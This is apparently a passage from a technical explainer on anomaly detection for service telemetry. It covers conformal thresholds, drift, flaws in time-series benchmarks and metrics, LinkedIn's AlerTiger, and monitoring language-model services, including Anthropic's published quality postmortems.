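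Training windows are unsuitable for setting the threshold because the detector has already fitted them. An autoencoder reconstructs them better than new windows, so their errors are too small and the threshold ends up too low. The problem is most extreme with nearest-neighbour scores. Each training window is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so with a $k$ of 1 the threshold is zero and nearly every new window raises an alert. Random held-out windows can overlap with training windows, which causes a milder version of the problem, so the operator should hold out whole days instead.

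Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe a method that turns the same held-out scores into a p-value:

$$p(X) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \geq s(X)\}}{n+1}$$

If four of the 999 scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent. Alerting whenever $p \leq \alpha$ is equivalent to using the threshold above, and it keeps the false alarm probability at or below $\alpha$ for any detector. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which roughly means that swapping a new normal window with any held-out one would not change the statistics. The guarantee does not cover recall, and even a detector that returns random numbers would satisfy it.

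It is also an average over possible held-out sets. With 999 independent windows and a 1 percent target, the real false alarm rate would typically be between 0.7 and 1.3 percent. Overlapping windows carry less information, so the range would be wider.

The number of held-out windows limits how strict the threshold can be. With $n$ held-out windows, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so 999 windows can't support a threshold below 0.1 percent. Contamination in these windows can also cause missed alerts. If 20 of the 999 come from an unnoticed incident, a repeat that scores slightly lower than all 20 has a p-value of at least 2.1 percent and raises no alert at a 1 percent threshold.

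A low false alarm rate can still mean frequent alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a target of 0.1 percent and notes that with a reading every ten seconds, this produces a false alarm about every three hours.

### A thousand alerts for nine anomalies

Suppose a company's AI agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps, completes 100,000 tasks a day. Each complete execution of a task is a run, and 1 run in 10,000 is anomalous. The detector flags 90 percent of anomalous runs (its recall) and 1 percent of normal runs (its false alarm rate).

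Of the 10 anomalous runs, the detector flags 9. It also flags 1 percent of the 99,990 normal runs, which is about 1,000. Precision is therefore 9 out of 1,009, or 0.9 percent. If checking an alert takes five minutes, the day's alerts take 84 hours of work. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of anomalous runs and $r$ the recall,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent for half the alerts to be correct at the same recall. The operator would need more than 11,000 held-out normal runs just to set the threshold for that rate.

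Real telemetry can be this difficult even when anomalies are much more common. *ECoLAD* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2026) tested ten detectors on a vehicle recording in which 2.2 percent of data points were anomalous. The best detector, a simple histogram method, had an average precision of about 6 percent across recall levels, compared with 2.2 percent for random scores.

The next table compares two ways to improve the agent example. The rates for the stricter threshold and the second check are assumptions.

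| Arrangement | True alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Stricter threshold: 70% recall, 0.1% false alarm rate | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |
| Second check that keeps 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones | 8 | 50 | 14% |

The second check has to examine only 1,009 runs, so it can be slow and use a lot of compute. For example, another language model could read each flagged run in full. But the check must use different evidence from the detector, because a second distance computed from the same embedding would probably confirm many of the same false alarms.

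Grouping reduces the number of alerts an operator has to open. Suppose the 1,000 false alarms have 50 causes, including one customer's odd script that triggers 200 of them, and the nine true alerts come from three incidents. If the grouping is accurate, the operator reviews 53 groups, three of them real incidents. Grouping helps much less if the false alarms are unrelated, and a real anomaly that is placed in a harmless group may go unread.

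Another option is to control precision directly with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues include in their software. The procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ runs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the tolerated share of false alerts, and flags the $k$ runs with the smallest p-values. With 100,000 runs and a $q$ of 10 percent, nine anomalies would be flagged without any other runs only if each had a p-value of 0.0009 percent or less. P-values this small require at least 111,000 held-out normal runs and a detector that separates anomalies very cleanly. Without such a detector, the procedure may flag nothing.

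### When normal behaviour drifts

All these thresholds depend on normal scores keeping the same distribution. Over six months, the chatbot's average answer grew from 375 tokens to 450, while the standard deviation stayed at 70. If the readings are roughly Gaussian, a limit of 538 tokens flags 1 percent of normal minutes in January and about 10 percent in July. Drift toward shorter answers is easier to overlook because it causes fewer false alarms, but the limit then misses answers that are now abnormally long.

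Recalibration means recomputing the threshold from recent normal scores, usually without retraining the encoder. If only the proportions of different normal behaviours have changed, the operator can reweight the old held-out scores instead. For example, if weekend traffic grows from a fifth of all windows to two fifths, held-out weekend windows should count for more. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that this works only if the held-out data already cover the new behaviour. If the shop starts serving customers in Japanese and the held-out set contains no Japanese conversations, reweighting will not help.

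Martinez Gil and colleagues adjust the weights continuously. Their method compares each new forecast error $S$ with past errors $S_i$, which have weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1 + \sum_i w_i \, \mathbf{1}[S_i \geq S]}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

If the detector is well calibrated, the p-values of normal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After every ten readings, the method adjusts the weights on past errors to bring recent p-values closer to an even spread. Errors from conditions similar to the current ones then count for more, which lets the method pick up daily cycles.

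On seven single-channel benchmarks, with the pretrained forecaster Chronos, the false alarm rate was 7.7 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for a fixed calibration, and average precision rose from 0.31 to 0.36. The gains are modest given how much results varied between datasets. The thresholds were chosen with the test labels to maximise F1, so the false alarm rates don't show what an operator would get by setting a target in advance.

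### Slow faults in a moving baseline

A threshold that adapts to the data can also adapt to a fault. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that their method detects the start of an anomaly and then quickly adapts to it. They present this as an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms, but it could be a serious problem for an operator who missed the first one.

Faults that grow slowly may never cause a noticeable alarm. Suppose a memory leak adds 0.1 seconds to the chatbot's latency every week, starting from a mean of 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.6. Each Monday the operator resets the threshold to the 99th percentile of the previous week's latencies. The share of minutes above the threshold then stays near 1.5 percent, which is easy to mistake for slightly imperfect calibration. After 30 weeks, mean latency has doubled to 6 seconds. A threshold fixed in the first week would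 flag half of all minutes by week 14.

Leaving every flagged window out of recalibration increases false alarms. On normal data, it removes the highest 1 percent of scores, which lowers the next threshold and roughly doubles the false alarm rate, and the rate rises further with each round. It is better to exclude only windows that someone has confirmed as anomalous, and to keep a fixed reference set of old telemetry. If recent telemetry looks normal compared with last week's but unusual compared with last spring's, a person should decide whether the change is drift or a fault.

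Conformal martingales make the comparison with a fixed reference more sensitive by accumulating weak evidence. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a version that starts at 1 and multiplies in a factor for each new p-value:

$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the total by 1.58, while a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Eleven windows in a row with a p-value of 0.1 bring the total to about 150, although none of them alone would raise an alert at a 1 percent threshold. If behaviour hasn't changed and each p-value is valid given the earlier ones, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent. Overlapping windows break the second condition, so the operator should use separate ones.

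### The 2026 cloud telemetry benchmark

Many published evaluations choose the threshold using the test data, which hides calibration problems and can inflate F1 scores. In *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (February 2026), Islam and Miranskyy trained on the first 70 percent of each series, tuned thresholds only on part of that training period, and tested on the last 30 percent.

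| Dataset | Source | Channels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAB | Cloud servers, sensors, taxi demand and others | 1 | 58 series |
| Microsoft | Production online services | 1 | 67 series |
| Exathlon | Data-processing jobs with deliberately caused faults | About 2,200 | 93 recordings |
| IBM Console | IBM's live cloud platform | About 117,000 | 4.5 months, every five minutes |

For IBM, they used only the channels on server errors. They compared an isolation forest with four autoencoders built on different networks: GRU, TCN, Transformer and TSMixer. To decide when to alert, they compared the average score over a short recent period, $\tilde\mu_t$, with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ over a longer one:

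$$L_t = 1 - Q\left(\frac{\tilde\mu_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the upper tail of the normal distribution. The detector raises an alert when $L_t$ exceeds a fixed threshold, typically around 0.999. On the benchmark's scale, an ideal detector scores 100 and one that never alerts scores 0. False alarms can push a score far below zero. The table shows four of the 29 subsets.

| Subset | GRU | TCN | Transformer | TSMixer | Isolation forest |
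|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, crash rate 2 | 36 | 33 | 32 | 30 | 0 |
| Exathlon, application 5 | 62 | 63 | 60 | 48 | 0 |
| Exathlon, application 9 | −7,929 | −8,292 | −6,648 | −3,235 | 47 |
| IBM, reduced channels | −12 | 0 | −10 | −14 | 0 |

To explain the contrast between applications 5 and 9, Islam and Miranskyy measured how far each time step's raw readings lay from the mean of the training period. In a recording from application 5, the distances at normal time steps stayed in the same range during the test, and anomalies stood out. In one from application 9, the distances climbed steadily even outside the labelled anomalies. The GRU detector flagged real anomalies there, but its false alarms outweighed them. The rolling mean $\mu_t$ didn't prevent this, perhaps because errors that keep rising stay above their own long-run average.

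Islam and Miranskyy say the isolation forest did better because it mostly stopped raising alerts during the shifted period. That can't be the whole explanation, because a detector that raises no alerts scores 0 and the isolation forest scored 47.

A score of zero also needs interpretation, since it was the best result on 12 of the 29 subsets. Six of these had no anomalies in the test period, so raising no alerts was correct. On four, no detector found any of the anomalies. On the other two, zero was the best score only because other detectors lost points for false alarms.

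Islam and Miranskyy conclude that near-zero and negative scores on production data often come from unstable calibration rather than a failure to detect anomalies. The evidence is strong for application 9 but weaker for IBM's telemetry, where the detectors rarely raised alerts, because an encoder that had learned nothing useful could produce the same result. Testing adaptive thresholds would help distinguish the two explanations, but Islam and Miranskyy leave that to future work.

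Their distance measure is useful on its own because it needs no labels or trained network. An operator can compute it for each day's telemetry and compare the result with those from similar days in the training period. If ordinary Tuesdays now lie well outside the range of earlier Tuesdays, the old threshold is probably no longer valid.

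## How far published detection results can be trusted

A published F1 score depends on the scoring rule, the labels and the threshold as well as on the detector. For years, many researchers used a scoring rule under which random anomaly scores could do about as well as the best detectors, often on data with wrong labels. Newer benchmarks have corrected much of this, and simple methods do well on them.

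### Point adjustment

If the chatbot's latency is abnormal for 100 minutes and the detector flags only one of them, recall counted minute by minute is 1 percent. But one alert may be enough, because an operator who investigates it will probably find the rest of the incident. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives this as the reason for point adjustment. This method counts a whole anomalous segment as flagged if the detector flags any point in it, then computes precision and recall.

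The rule also rewards luck. Take 10,000 points, of which 5 percent are anomalous, in segments of 100, and a detector that flags 5 percent of all points at random. Without adjustment, precision and recall are both 0.05, and so is F1. With adjustment, the chance of hitting a given segment at least once is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

About 497 of the 500 anomalous points now count as found. The detector also flags 5 percent of the 9,500 normal points, which is 475 false alarms. Precision is 497/972, or 0.51, recall is 0.994, and F1 is 0.68.

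A random detector can score even higher by flagging fewer points. Its F1 is 0.77 when it flags 2 percent of points. If the segments are 1,000 points long, flagging 0.5 percent gives an F1 of 0.95.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) showed in theory and in experiments that a random score could be rated as highly as a state-of-the-art detector. *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test alongside published detectors. The table gives some of the second paper's F1 scores with and without point adjustment (PA).

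| Detector | SWaT, PA | SWaT | WADI, PA | WADI | SMD, PA | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.783 | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.080 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.560 | 0.209 | 0.923 | 0.426 |
| GDN (graph neural network) | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.347 | 0.929 | 0.526 |
| OmniAnomaly (recurrent network) | 0.831 | 0.773 | 0.387 | 0.281 | 0.804 | 0.415 |
| PCA error | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.621 | 0.501 | 0.921 | 0.572 |

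With adjustment, the random detector beat all seven published detectors in the comparison on SWaT and WADI. Without adjustment, PCA error had the best score on all three datasets. (The paper describes the random flags as coin flips, but on SWaT, where 12 percent of points are anomalous, a coin flip can't get past an F1 of about 0.36. The 0.963 presumably comes from random scores with a well-chosen threshold.)

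Several proposed fixes keep the idea behind the rule. *Navigating the Metric Maze* suggests computing precision before the adjustment, which lowers the random detector's score in the worked example from 0.68 to about 0.10. Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which adjusts a segment only if the detector flags at least K percent of it. With K at 20, the random detector would need 20 hits in a segment where it averages five. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes event-wise scoring, which counts each segment once regardless of length, so one lucky hit on a long incident can't outweigh dozens of false alarms.

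### Wrong labels and easy anomalies

The test data had problems of their own. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined the most popular collections, from Yahoo, NASA, the software company Numenta and the group that published SMD. They called a problem trivial if one line of standard code could solve it. A typical line flags any time step at which the reading jumps by more than a constant:

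$$|x_t - x_{t-1}| > b$$

Other versions set the limit from the mean and standard deviation of recent jumps. One-liners of this kind solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, and a single constant was enough for 193 of them. Wu and Keogh used the labels to search for the constants for each series, so the one-liners aren't usable detectors. But their success means that a high score on this data is weak evidence that a complicated method was necessary.

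Some labels are also doubtful. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserve a label just as much, such as Independence Day, Labor Day and a large street protest. A detector that flagged Labor Day lost points for it. In one NASA series, a signal freezes three times in nearly the same way, but only one freeze is labelled.

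They also found that in three NASA series, more than half of the test data is one long anomaly, although anomalies are supposed to be rare. Many Yahoo anomalies come near the end of the series, probably because recording stopped when the system failed, so a detector that always flags the last point scores well.

Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning all four collections because they consider the data too flawed to fix. Parts of the comparisons for CARLA and CALAD use this data, through NASA's MSL and SMAP datasets, as do CAPMix's results on SMD. Wu and Keogh's replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, has 250 single-channel series with exactly one anomaly each. They made one series by replacing a single right footstep with a left one in a recording of a person with a limp.

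### TSB-AD

In *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu and Paparrizos disagree with parts of this diagnosis. They argue that easy anomalies can stay in a benchmark because sophisticated detectors often miss them. They also object to limiting each series to one anomaly, since real faults recur and the limit leaves other unusual stretches unlabelled.

Their own benchmark, TSB-AD, contains 870 single-channel and 200 multichannel series from 40 datasets. Four people inspected the candidate series and removed those with inconsistent labels or implausibly many anomalies. They also ran detectors on the data to help judge the labels. A label that no detector can match may be wrong, or it may mark a hard case.

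The curation also introduces a bias towards anomalies that existing detectors can already find. To get more single-channel series, Liu and Paparrizos split multichannel recordings into channels, ran several detectors on each, and kept channels whose best score was in the top 40 percent on every measure.

They tuned 40 detectors on about 15 percent of the data and compared them on most of the rest. Sub-PCA, which scores short windows by their PCA error, did best on single-channel series, and more than half of the top twelve methods there were statistical. Neural networks did better on multichannel series. The published ranking for those lists a plain convolutional network (CNN) first, OmniAnomaly second and PCA third, although the accompanying text lists the two networks second and third. Elaborate transformers generally did worse than simple networks on both kinds of series.

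Sarfraz and colleagues offer one explanation for the strength of simple methods. They trained a linear model to imitate each deep detector's outputs, then used the imitation to detect anomalies. On SWaT, GDN had an F1 of 0.810 and its linear imitation 0.808. On WADI, with a subset of its channels, the scores were 0.571 and 0.543. For TranAD, a transformer, they were 0.799 and 0.800 on SWaT, and 0.511 and 0.572 on WADI. A linear function was enough for the anomalies in these tests, whatever else the networks had learned. The datasets may be as much the reason as the networks. A non-linear model has few chances to show an advantage on a benchmark where, as Pinet and colleagues found, most anomalies are single channels leaving their usual range.

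### Simple, pretrained and contrastive detectors in 2026

PCA is still a hard baseline to beat, but its ranking against OmniAnomaly can change with the test setup even on the same dataset, so a small lead in a results table is weak evidence that one method is better. *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (Alves, Martins and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on all 28 SMD servers, with 100 runs per server and identical thresholding. PCA was comparable with point adjustment and better without it, though results varied widely between servers. Özer and colleagues used 22 of the servers and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which was 0.50 for OmniAnomaly and 0.45 for PCA.

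Pretrained models have a mixed record. On TSB-AD's single-channel series, MOMENT ranked fifth with fine-tuning and sixth without it. The forecasters TimesFM and Chronos ranked first and third on single-point anomalies, but statistical methods did better on longer ones. Liu and Paparrizos attribute this to the short history such models use to forecast, which fits what Uray and colleagues saw on the water plant data. Liu and Paparrizos also warn that MOMENT's pretraining data included anomaly detection datasets, so some of its success may be due to memorization.

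*KPI-Aware Multimodal Anomaly Detection for 5G and Open RAN Telemetry* (Salavati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness of forecast errors: they discard the signal's level. A phone's signal strength can be steady, and so easy to forecast, both beside the mast and at the edge of its range. The error is small in both places, but an operator needs to know whether the signal is strong or weak to interpret dropped data. The paper's detector, KAC, therefore pairs Chronos-2's forecast errors with a short text summary of the channels. Its contrastive training treats the text and errors for the same channel and window as a positive pair, and draws negatives from other windows in the batch. KAC did well on telecom telemetry, and Nokia now runs it alongside its existing pipeline without acting on its output. However, KAC trains on labelled anomalies, so its results don't show what contrastive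 learning can do with unlabelled telemetry.

Most of the favourable evidence for contrastive learning without labels comes from the developers of each method. No contrastive detector appears in TSB-AD's top twelve for either single-channel or multichannel series. *PaAno* (2026), the predecessor of *PaAno+*, reports first place on the benchmark's single-channel part using learned embeddings of short patches. Its developers use no point adjustment and several measures that don't depend on a threshold, so the claim is more credible than most, but somebody else should reproduce it.

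### Metrics for rare anomalies

AUROC makes detectors look more useful than they are when anomalies are rare. The agent detector described earlier has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false alarm rate. If its scores carry no information beyond that one threshold, its AUROC is about 0.945, although only 0.9 percent of its alerts are correct. Its area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is about 0.008, which much better reflects how many false alerts an operator would have to handle.

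A random detector's AUPRC is roughly the share of anomalies in the data. The best detector scored 0.06 on the car recording, well above the random level there, but the same score on SWaT would be only about half the random level. Scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable without this baseline.

Both measures penalise an alert that comes a minute before the labelled start, even though labellers rarely know the start so precisely. Liu and Paparrizos recommend VUS-PR, which was the least sensitive to small shifts in time in their tests. It puts a tolerance buffer around each labelled segment, gives partial credit to alerts inside the buffer, and combines the areas under the precision–recall curves for different buffer widths.

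A wider buffer also makes chance hits more likely. In one of their small examples, a random score had an AUROC of 0.56 but a VUS-ROC, the equivalent with buffers, of 0.72. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score $V_{\text{rand}}$ that a random detector would be expected to get:

$$\text{Adj}(V) = \frac{V - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{rand}}]}{V_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{rand}}]}$$

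With a maximum of 1 and a random level of 0.72, a VUS-ROC of 0.80 becomes 0.29.

Even when a metric gives a single random detector a low score, researchers can still get a high score by trying many random seeds and publishing the best result. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested this on the UCR archive. The table shows the percentage of series on which random detectors reached at least 90 percent of the best score from six real detectors. Affiliation-F1 is a metric that rewards alerts close in time to an anomaly.

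| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 11 | 60 | 98 |
| AUROC | 4 | 25 | 60 |
| VUS-ROC | 4 | 25 | 60 |
| AUPRC | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| VUS-PR | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The reason is clearest with a slowly changing random score. It gives all the points of a short anomaly about the same value, so they rank close together, with roughly a one in ten chance of falling in the top tenth. If they do, the AUROC is above 0.9. In ten attempts, the chance of at least one such result is 65 percent. AUPRC stays low because normal points far outnumber anomalous ones even in the top tenth. Lyu's study is a single-author preprint and its six real detectors are all classical, but the difference between the two groups of metrics is large and is a good reason to prefer precision–recall measures.

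An operator with few people to read alerts may care more about recall at a fixed false alarm rate. Salavati and colleagues report recall at a false alarm rate of 2.5 percent. For a chatbot with 1,440 windows a day, that rate would still produce about 36 false alarms, so the fixed rate has to match what the operator can handle.

None of these measures accounts for how soon the alert came. Wu and Keogh imagine a pump that weakens over ten days and spoils a batch each night. A detector that flags only the first night could save all ten batches, and one that flags only the last could save one, but both get the same F1 score. Detection delay, the time from the start of an anomaly to the first alert, measures this difference, but it must be reported with the false alarm rate because a detector that alerts constantly has no delay. *TimeSeriesBench* counts an anomaly as found only if the detector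 flags it within the first $k$ time steps. Under this rule, with $k=5$, the random detector's recall in the worked example falls from 99 to 23 percent.

### Choosing the threshold on test data

Many published F1 scores are the highest over all possible thresholds, and finding that threshold requires the test labels. An operator must set the threshold in advance, so the published figure is an upper limit on the F1 that the same anomaly scores could give in use. The gap can be very large if normal behaviour drifts between training and test, because the best threshold is chosen on data that already includes the drift. Many of the zero and negative scores in the cloud telemetry benchmark came from thresholds fixed in advance.

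Sarfraz and colleagues also used the threshold that scored best on the test data, to stay comparable with earlier papers, though they say they weren't content with this. They also report only the best of several ways to normalise each detector's errors. On the reduced WADI data, PCA's F1 ranged from 0.513 to 0.654 depending on the normalisation, a wider range than the 0.083 gap between the best PCA and the best GDN. AUPRC at least doesn't require choosing a threshold, and by that measure GDN moves ahead of PCA on SWaT, with 0.762 against 0.744. Their case that deep detectors offer little over simple ones still holds, but their claim that PCA is the best detector is weaker.

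### From servers and spacecraft to AI services

Chatbots run on servers, so SMD's 38 channels of server metrics are relevant to detecting an overloaded machine. Operators can also use benchmarks like this to reject detectors, since one that can't beat PCA error on server data isn't worth the extra trouble of running. But these benchmarks don't measure how well a detector would detect a change in refusal rate or answer length.

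Detector rankings on server data did not carry over to car data in tests by Özer and colleagues. OmniAnomaly, USAD (another autoencoder) and PCA were the top three of ten detectors on the server dataset SMD, but all three were in the lower half on the car recording. The local outlier factor, a classical neighbour-based method, rose from last to third. One car recording is too little evidence to show which detector suits cars, but the change in rankings is a reason not to choose a detector for a chatbot from a server leaderboard.

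Anomalies are also far more common in benchmarks than in deployment. About 5 percent of the points in TSB-AD's evaluation data are anomalous. At that rate, the agent detector's precision would be 83 percent instead of 0.9 percent. Liu and Paparrizos keep only anomalies that a detector could recognise from the series alone. That is a fair test of detectors, but it excludes cases such as the wrong delivery charge, which leaves the chatbot's telemetry unchanged.

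*TAB* (2025) adds another large collection, with 29 public multichannel datasets, and *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), written from an industry perspective, calls for more. When researchers test detectors on agents using benign and anomalous runs from different datasets, a detector can succeed by recognising the dataset.

An operator can learn more from a small test on the service itself. For the chatbot, this could mean running the detector, with its threshold already fixed, on a month of telemetry collected after training. The test would use the incidents that staff recorded in that month and some injected faults. The useful results are the number of alerts per day, the incidents caught and the delay in detecting each one. PCA error and a few fixed limits can be run on the same month for comparison. A month will usually contain few real incidents, though, and a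 detector that catches five out of five could still have a true recall of only 55 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

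## Monitoring production models and language-model services

Many production AI systems are predictive models that output scores rather than text. A job site might use one to estimate how likely a member is to click on a listing, given input features such as the member's industry and recent searches. The model's telemetry records these features and the output scores. A language-model service's inputs and outputs are text, so its operator first has to decide what to measure.

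LinkedIn built AlerTiger to monitor its predictive models before most companies ran language models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) described the system after it had monitored most of LinkedIn's production models for over a year.

### How AlerTiger finds a broken feature

AlerTiger works with daily summaries. For each input feature, it computes the mean, standard deviation, quantiles and coverage, which is the share of values that are neither missing nor a default such as zero. A failed data pipeline can fill a feature with zeros without causing an error, but a drop in coverage reveals this. AlerTiger also summarises the output scores and records how much traffic each model gets.

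Each summary is a separate time series $T$, and a two-stage neural network checks its latest value. The first stage forecasts this value from the previous 14 or 28 days and the day of the week. It outputs an expected value $\hat{T}$ and a range from $\hat{T}_l$ to $\hat{T}_u$, whose bounds are trained with quantile losses at 2.5 and 97.5 percent. The forecast leaves out the last three days so that a new fault doesn't immediately become the expected behaviour, a problem TimesFM had on the water plant data. The width of the range also depends on how irregular the series normally is from week to week.

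The second stage is a classifier that estimates the probability of an anomaly from the differences between the actual value and the three forecasts. AlerTiger flags the value only if it lies outside the range and this probability is at least 0.2.

Optional filters then remove anomalies that last less than two days and those in models with under 3 percent of a product's traffic. Another filter requires a minimum severity:

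$$\frac{|T-\hat{T}|}{\hat{T}_u-\hat{T}_l} \geq 1.3$$

If a feature's expected coverage is 96 percent, with a range of 95 to 97, coverage must fall by 2.6 points to pass this filter.

Finally, AlerTiger combines the flagged series into one email per model. By default, it monitors the mean and coverage of every feature plus the mean score, and a single flagged series triggers the email. A model with 10 features has 21 such series, so false alarms add up as they do with fixed limits on many channels. The email includes the affected features' importance and distributions to help the owners find the cause.

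### Single features and supervised training

AlerTiger scores features one at a time, so it can't detect a changed relationship between two features that each look normal. Xu and colleagues accepted this limitation because LinkedIn's models have different numbers of features. A multichannel detector would need separate training for each of thousands of models, many of which are soon replaced. AlerTiger rescales the history of each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so one network can check series from any model.

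Rescaling also makes supervised training practical. Once features are on the common scale, a sudden drop looks much the same in any of them, so labels from a few models can serve the whole company. Model owners in three teams labelled more than 300 series, marking 693 anomalous intervals. They looked for brief spikes and lasting changes in level. Xu and colleagues preferred labels because unsupervised detectors tend to produce many false alerts.

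The test of the system covered more than 1,000 models, which had only 18 anomalous intervals in total. ARIMA and Prophet, two standard forecasting methods, raise an alert whenever a value falls outside their forecast range.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlerTiger, no filters | 0.47 | 1.00 | 35 minutes |
| AlerTiger, all filters | 0.50 | 0.94 | not reported |
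| AlerTiger, no classifier or filters | 0.46 | 1.00 | not reported |
| ARIMA | 0.45 | 0.94 | 1 hour 28 minutes |
| Prophet | 0.44 | 1.00 | 14 hours |

With 18 anomalies, a recall of 0.94 means one was missed. AlerTiger's precision implies about 20 false alerts and ARIMA's about 21, and the supervised classifier removed only about one false alert. These differences are too small to show that AlerTiger is more accurate, though it was clearly faster. Recall may also be overestimated for every method, because the labels come from problems that model owners noticed or fixed.

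A precision of about one half is respectable when only 0.14 percent of days are anomalous, and the alerts led to useful repairs. In one case, a change to the website's interface altered the tracking data and shifted nine of a model's features. The team retrained the model, and a business metric improved. In another, several important features of a new model had the same value for every member because the live system was using defaults. The team paused the rollout until it had fixed them.

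### What a language-model service adds

A language model reads the whole prompt before it writes the first token of its answer, then produces the remaining tokens one after another. The operator can therefore split latency into the time to first token (TTFT) and the average time per output token (TPOT). For an answer of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{latency} \approx \text{TTFT} + (n-1) \cdot \text{TPOT}$$

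The shop's chatbot normally takes 3 seconds to generate 375 tokens. If the first token arrives after 0.4 seconds, each later one takes about 7 milliseconds. In the earlier example of long answers that arrived too fast, 480 tokens took 2.1 seconds, which is about 3.5 milliseconds per later token if the first took the same 0.4 seconds. Measuring time per token therefore turns a joint anomaly in length and latency into an unusual value in a single channel, which even a fixed limit could catch.

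| Channel | What it measures | A harmless reason for it to change |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | The wait before an answer starts | Longer prompts |
| Time per output token | Writing speed after that | More requests served together |
| Tokens per request | Length of prompts and answers | Customers pasting in long documents |
| Queue length and batch size | Waiting requests, and requests processed together | Evening traffic |
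| Accelerator counters | Power, clock speed and memory use of graphics cards (GPUs) or similar chips | A power limit set to save energy |
| Refusal rate | Share of prompts that the model declines | More questions on restricted topics |
| Prompt and answer embeddings | Subject and style of the text | A new product |

Batching makes these channels harder to interpret. The server processes many requests together to keep its accelerators busy, so one customer's wait depends on other customers' requests.

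A channel's definition also affects which problems it can show. Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Microservices*, restarted a faulty copy of a model, which temporarily reduced the service's capacity. The TTFT readings didn't show the reduction, probably because the serving software vLLM measured only requests that had already left the queue. Operators who use such a metric should also record queueing time.

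An operator can monitor the text itself by passing prompts and answers through a ready-made text encoder and comparing the embeddings with those from normal operation. Averaging the embeddings over an hour takes little compute but can hide small groups of unusual prompts. If 1 percent of prompts move to a new subject, the average moves by only 1 percent of the distance between the old and new subjects. Scoring each prompt by its distance from its nearest neighbours among normal prompts would reveal the group more clearly.

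Answer embeddings are better suited to detecting an unusual subject or language than a false statement. For example, the embedding of an answer with the wrong delivery charge is probably very close to that of the correct answer.

### Worse answers from healthy servers

The hardest faults to detect leave the service fast and available while its answers get worse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of such faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and early September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026, when the faults affected the programming tool Claude Code and two related products.

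The last column of the table lists telemetry that each change probably affected. Anthropic doesn't publish these figures, though it has linked the March 26 bug to cache misses.

| Start | What went wrong | Effect on answers | Telemetry likely to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2025 | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer prompts | Lower quality | Short prompts on long-prompt servers |
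| August 25, 2025 | A configuration error disturbed the choice of tokens | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Unexpected scripts in answers |
| August 25–26, 2025 | New code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token | Lower quality | Average probability of chosen tokens |
| March 4, 2026 | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Seemed less intelligent | Lower latency, fewer tokens |
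| March 26, 2026 | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from resumed sessions | Forgetful, repetitive | More cache misses |
| April 16, 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of answers | Worse code | Shorter answers |

Users began complaining about degraded responses from Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback until they became more frequent late in the month. Its evaluations didn't show the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic gives no latency or hardware readings for the period, so we can't conclude that they stayed normal.

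According to the 2026 account, Anthropic confirmed early on that its inference layer was unaffected. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use initially reproduced the problems, and users again noticed them first. Some also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly, which Anthropic attributes to cache misses from the March 26 bug.

All three of the 2026 changes were supposed to make the service faster or its answers shorter. An operator who has just released such a change will expect latency or token counts to fall, and may take the drop as proof that the change worked. A detector could flag the shift but couldn't determine whether the answers were still good enough.

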